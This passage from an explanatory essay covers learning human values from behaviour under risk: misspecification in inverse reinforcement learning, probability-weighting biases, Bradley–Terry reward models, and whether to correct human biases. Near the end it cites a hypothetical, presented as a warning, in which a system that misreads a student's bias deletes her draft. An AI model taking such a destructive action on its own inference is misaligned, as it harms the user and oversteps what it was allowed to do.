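| 0.1 | 5.26 | 2.60 | 18.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.4 |
| 0.9 | 9.09 | 9.40 | 7.9 |

A system that fits a single worth to all the choices would get an intermediate estimate and treat the remaining errors as noise. Its developers would miss the drift unless they checked the errors separately at each probability.

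### How much a wrong model matters

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell in 2000 gave two reasons for doing it: to model how people and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function that makes it behave well. The wrong reward function is good enough for an agent that only has to copy an expert, as long as it copies well, but an agent that has to serve a person in new situations needs one that reflects what she wants.

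Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors an observer can make in modelling the chooser and still infer the chooser's reward function successfully. They assume unlimited data and compare the inferred reward function with the true one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The inference passes their weaker test if both functions make the same policies optimal, and passes the stricter test if both also rank all the other policies in the same order.

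A model that assumes the person always takes the best action fails both tests if it is wrong in any way. The softmax model, which Skalse and Abate call Boltzmann rationality, passes the stricter test only if its error is in the temperature, because a wrong temperature rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. It passes the weaker test for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

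The person with k = 2 doesn't meet that condition. She usually takes 4 sure points over an even chance of the prize, although the gamble is worth 5 on average. In this choice she behaves like a linear agent who believes her chance of winning is one in three. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models can guarantee a correct inference if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities the person uses. They prove the same for the discount factor, a result that surprised them because researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily.

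These tests count even a tiny error as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace them with a distance between reward functions. Before measuring this distance, they remove differences that can't affect the ranking of policies and put both functions on the same scale. Otherwise, multiplying every reward by 100 would make the distance large without changing any ranking. They conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

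In the lottery example, a mild error in the model causes only a mild error in the estimate. With k = 1.1, the system would infer a worth of 9.52 at even odds. But that example has one unknown number, whereas Skalse and Abate allow a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. Their result is about the worst case, so we can't tell from it how large the error would be for a typical person and task.

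Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, measured the loss in simulations. The choosers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties, and each move could slip sideways. Overconfident choosers overestimated the chance of the most likely result, and underconfident ones underestimated it. An algorithm inferred the rewards from the choosers' behaviour, and Shah and colleagues calculated what share of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards.

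The table gives the percentages for four methods. The first three used a neural network to imitate the chooser's planning, and the fourth used an almost exact calculation instead.

| Simulated chooser | Network, best action assumed | Network, softmax assumed | Network, bias learned | Calculation, best action assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87 | 74 | 89 | 98 |
| Overconfident | 88 | 71 | 87 | 98 |
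| Underconfident | 88 | 75 | 89 | 99 |
| Unbiased, noisy | 9 | 91 | 91 | 9 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7 | 84 | 86 | 9 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 87 | 91 | 92 | 92 |

For choosers without noise, ignoring their errors about probability barely reduced performance. Ignoring noise severely reduced performance for two of the three noisy choosers. Learning the bias did better on average than assuming either standard model, but using a network instead of the calculation lowered performance by about ten percentage points for an unbiased chooser without noise.

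Shah and colleagues point out that a system can earn nearly all the reward in these grids by finding the best square and staying there. A system that valued a 10-point square at 6.67 would therefore still score well, as long as no other square seemed better. The simulations are reassuring about tasks with one clear goal, but they provide little evidence about tasks where a system must trade one good against another.

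### Caution or disappointment

Behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both a person's bias and her values. Shah and colleagues describe a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function if the observer allows every possible way of planning. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises the negative of that reward.

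The person with k = 2 presents a less extreme version of the problem. Suppose another person weights probabilities linearly but feels disappointed when she loses, and the disappointment is as bad as losing the amount Q at which she valued the lottery. Her value for a chance p of a prize x then satisfies

Q = px − (1 − p)Q.

This is the same equation as for k = 2, so she also values an even chance of 10 points at 3.33. We can't tell the two people apart from their choices between sure amounts and single-prize lotteries, whatever the probability of winning. A helpful system might still treat them differently. It could interpret the first person's caution as a side effect of how she learned, whereas the second person is protecting herself from something she really dislikes.

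Shah and colleagues avoid the general impossibility by assuming that the person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either she is close to optimal or the observer knows her rewards in some tasks. They acknowledge that the first assumption is strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

### Recovering an attitude to risk

An observer that knows the rewards can try to recover the function a person applies to her prediction errors. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2020), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model people as the kind of learner that Shen and colleagues studied, with separate powers and multipliers for positive and negative errors. Their algorithm searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable under softmax.

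The search requires knowing how each parameter affects the Q-values. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that these effects satisfy an equation similar to the Bellman equation, so repeated calculation can find them too. Because the search can get stuck at a poor solution, they start it from five random guesses and keep the best result.

The algorithm was tested on simulated agents in a grid where a move went in the intended direction 93% of the time. The agents ranged from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse. Given 1,000 paths from each agent, the algorithm found functions that reproduced that agent's most likely path. It also worked when the fitted function differed slightly from the one the agent used. The fitted function had a finite slope at zero and was much faster to fit.

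Success here means that the fitted agent behaved like the original, even if its parameters differed. When the acceptance level is zero, as in these tests, doubling both multipliers leaves the long-run Q-values unchanged, so only their ratio can be inferred from choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar also gave the algorithm the rewards, the softmax temperature and the reference point. They leave estimating the reference point and acceptance level to future work.

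Data at a single probability also can't identify the weighting curve. A learner with m = 1 and k = 2 and a learner with m = 2 and k = 4 both give a 50% chance a weight of one third, but they give a 10% chance weights of 0.053 and 0.143, respectively.

An observer who knows neither the prize's worth to a person nor the person's attitude to risk can begin with choices without risk. If the person is indifferent between the prize and 10 sure points, the prize is worth 10 points to her whatever k is. Since she values an even chance of the prize at 3.33 points, she gives that chance a weight of one third, provided her utility for points is linear.

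In longer tasks, the observer may need to see the person in several environments. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes earlier work in which researchers could only partly identify an attitude to risk from one environment, so they designed more environments to narrow it down. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a related 2022 result that if environments differ enough in their transition probabilities, an inferred reward function can carry over to a new one even though the observer hasn't fully identified it.

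A bias can even help an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person would move away from a hole whichever of two rewards she preferred, so an observer couldn't infer her preference from the move. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so the observer can tell which it is.

### Where a reward model gets its scale

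Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers is better, and train a reward model on these judgements. The usual link between scores and judgements is the Bradley–Terry formula. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / [1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)].

This is the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. If a share q of judgements favours A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln[q/(1 − q)], which is 1.39 for a share of 80% and 4.60 for 99%.

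The size of the gap therefore depends on how consistently people prefer one answer, which may differ from how much they prefer it. Almost everyone might prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, though few would care much. Only 80% might prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, because the danger is hard to spot. The reward model would then raise the score more than three times as much for correcting the spelling as for removing the danger.

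Different groups of judges can also produce the same 80% share. Each judge might choose A 80% of the time, or four in five might always choose A while the rest always choose B. The formula gives the same gap in both cases, but in the second the gap reflects how many judges hold each view and doesn't measure how strongly they hold it.

When developers train a language model to maximise the average score, they treat these gaps as differences in utility. Suppose one way of answering always gains 1.39 over a baseline answer, and another gains 4.60 with probability 35% and otherwise nothing. Training favours the second, because its average gain is 1.61. But if the two improvements mattered equally to people and differed only in how easy they were to notice, the first way of answering would be almost three times as good, because it always produces its improvement.

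In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, Lambert says the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives designers a theoretical justification for treating preferences as expected utility. But he doubts that the theorem's assumptions hold for human feedback. Preferences can change as a person judges many answers in a row and depend on how the screen presents the choices. At best, he argues, a reward model compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

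The theorem also derives its utilities from choices between lotteries, whereas judges usually compare two definite answers. Developers could test the scale by adding some lotteries. Suppose answer C scores 0, B scores 1.39 and A scores 4.60. If the scores are utilities, a judge should be indifferent between B for sure and a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. If she is indifferent only when the chance of A is 60%, and she weights probabilities linearly, B's utility is 60% of the way from C's to A's. But a judge with k = 2 gives a 60% chance a weight of 0.43, so developers would also need to account for probability weighting.

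A simpler check uses only ordinary comparisons. If A is preferred to B in 80% of judgements and B is preferred to C in 80%, the gaps add up to 2.77, so the formula predicts that A will be preferred to C in 94%. A very different result would show that a single scale doesn't fit the judgements.

### Choices, reports or corrected values

Researchers disagree about what a system should learn from people's choices and feedback. One option is to take choices at face value, since they show what drives behaviour and people have to live with the consequences. Lambert objects that a choice may not express a preference, and that what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to have.

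Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She misjudged how long the work would take, but a system that took her behaviour at face value might infer that she likes to lose sleep over a deadline she then misses.

Asking the student would probably clear this up, since she could say that she hates losing or that she thought the odds were worse than they were. This is the main argument for reports. But a report doesn't automatically settle what a choice meant, because earlier experiments showed that people can overestimate how likely a rare event is and still choose as if it were less likely than it is.

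A third proposal is to learn the values a person would hold after correcting her mistakes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, show how a system could separate goals from mistaken beliefs. In their example, a person wants an agent to reach treasure on a grid quickly and compares two short paths. She prefers the one that ends at the left edge because she wrongly believes the agent will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A system that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes she knows it too, could mistakenly infer that she highly values the left edge itself.

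Marklund and Van Roy instead score each path by the rewards along it plus the person's estimate of what will follow. The system uses her choices to learn the rewards and the estimates separately. Her high opinion of the left edge then goes into the estimates, where it can be wrong without affecting the rewards. They prove that the learned rewards match her preferences over long-run outcomes if some reward function can express those preferences and her choices between short paths are consistent with some way of imagining the future.

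Their first condition is that the person wants to maximise an expected sum of rewards, which means linear weighting. Suppose the person with k = 2 stops at the point where an even chance of the prize begins. Her estimate of what follows is 3.33, which the method can attribute to a mistaken belief that the chance of winning is one in three. It would then recover the prize's correct worth of 10 and discard her caution. That is the right result if her caution comes only from how she learned, but for the person who dreads disappointment, the method would discard something she cares about.

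A system that corrects for the wrong bias can also do worse than one that corrects for none. In Shah and colleagues' example, a system might attribute the student's behaviour to a bias towards short-term rewards, conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

### Reproducing human weighting or removing it

Researchers also disagree about whether to train an AI system to weight probabilities as people do. Lepel and Barakat, whose algorithm optimises prospect theory's value of the total reward, argue for doing so, using the example of a system that helps a doctor treat chronic pain. A fall in pain from 7 to 5 may feel different to a patient whose reference point is 3 than to one whose reference point is 5. A patient may also mind a two-point rise more than she welcomes a two-point fall, and she may give too much or too little weight to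 a small chance of dependency or overdose. Lepel and Barakat want the system to follow such preferences, which its designers could take from surveys or earlier studies.

The case for reproducing the curves is strongest where they describe how outcomes feel to the patient, because she is the one in pain. It is weaker for probability weighting. Suppose a treatment brings relief worth 3 points and has a 1% chance of a harm worth −100, so the expected harm is 1 point. Prospect theory's median curve for losses gives the 1% chance a weight of 0.04, which raises the harm to 4 points, so the system would advise against the treatment. A patient who understood that only one in a hundred people suffers the harm might disagree with that advice. She might also object if the system chose her treatment at random, which can be the best policy under Lepel and Barakat's objective.

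Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, apply prospect theory at every step instead of to the total. Their agents had to reach a target while avoiding obstacles. They report that these agents behaved more like a human user would than agents trained on expected cost did. But splitting a chance over several steps changes its value under such a rule, so designers who want human-like weighting still have to decide where to apply it. They also have to decide whether to copy people who have read the odds or people who have learned them from outcomes, since the two groups weight rare events differently.

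Imitation is easier to defend when the system has to predict people. A system that plays against a person, or drives near one, needs to know what she will do even if she is making a mistake. It can use a realistic model of her without adopting her probability weighting for its own decisions. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), for example, models repeated games with agents that learn payoffs by Q-learning and then choose by prospect value.

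The case for removing the weighting is strongest when choices repeat. Suppose the person with k = 2 chooses 100 times between 4 sure points and an even chance of 10 points. If she always takes the sure points, she gets 400. Always gambling would pay 500 on average, and less than 400 under 2% of the time. If her caution is only a product of how she learned, a system that gambled for her would almost certainly leave her better off.

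Someone who really feels the disappointment could reply that this leaves out how losing feels. She would lose about 50 of the 100 gambles, and each loss would feel like losing another 3.33 points. Subtracting these 167 points from 500 leaves 333, which is less than the 400 she gets by playing safe. The argument from repetition is also weaker for a choice she makes only once. Whether a system should remove the weighting therefore depends on whether she really feels the disappointment, which her choices between these gambles can't reveal.

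### Asking for both

Collecting choices and reports from the same person can help establish that fact. An experimenter could begin with choices between sure things, then offer lotteries with several probabilities and at least two prize sizes. After some of the choices, the experimenter would ask the person how likely she thought a win was, how often she remembered winning, and how she would feel if she lost.

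Suppose her choices fit k = 2 at even odds. If she puts the chance of winning at one in three, that error may explain her choices, and correct information should change them. If she gives the right odds and says she would hate to lose, her caution may be part of what she wants. If she gives the right odds and expects no disappointment, the experimenter could show her what her choices would earn over 100 rounds and let her revise them. A revision would be some evidence that she regards the original choices as a mistake.

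The reports could influence the choices, as they seemed to in Szollosi and colleagues' experiments. Some participants should therefore only choose and others only report, so the experimenter can measure the effect of doing both.

Choices with known rewards can also help a system interpret choices with unknown ones, as in one of Shah and colleagues' algorithms. Suppose a person's choices between lotteries over points give k = 2, and she values an even chance of some new prize the same as 2 sure points. The prize is then worth 6 points to her, but a system that assumed linear weighting would infer 4. The correction fails if her attitude to risk is different for the new prize, as the monkeys' attitude differed between juice and tokens, so the experimenter should check it against some choices in which she is certain to get the new prize if she picks it.

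Developers of reward models could make similar additions. They could show a judge the same pair of answers more than once, some time apart, to separate her own inconsistency from disagreement between judges. They could also ask how much better the preferred answer is, which would help distinguish an obvious but trivial improvement from an important one that is hard to see. Judges may use a rating scale differently, so developers would need all of them to rate a few of the same pairs to make their ratings comparable.

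When an experimenter invites people to revise their choices, her explanation of a mistake can persuade them that they made one. Gambling looks more sensible when people see the total over 100 rounds than when they see the chance of losing the next round. To test for this influence, the experimenter could show half the participants one description first and half the other, then show everyone both. If the two halves end up making different choices, the revisions partly reflect the order of the descriptions and are weaker evidence of what people value.
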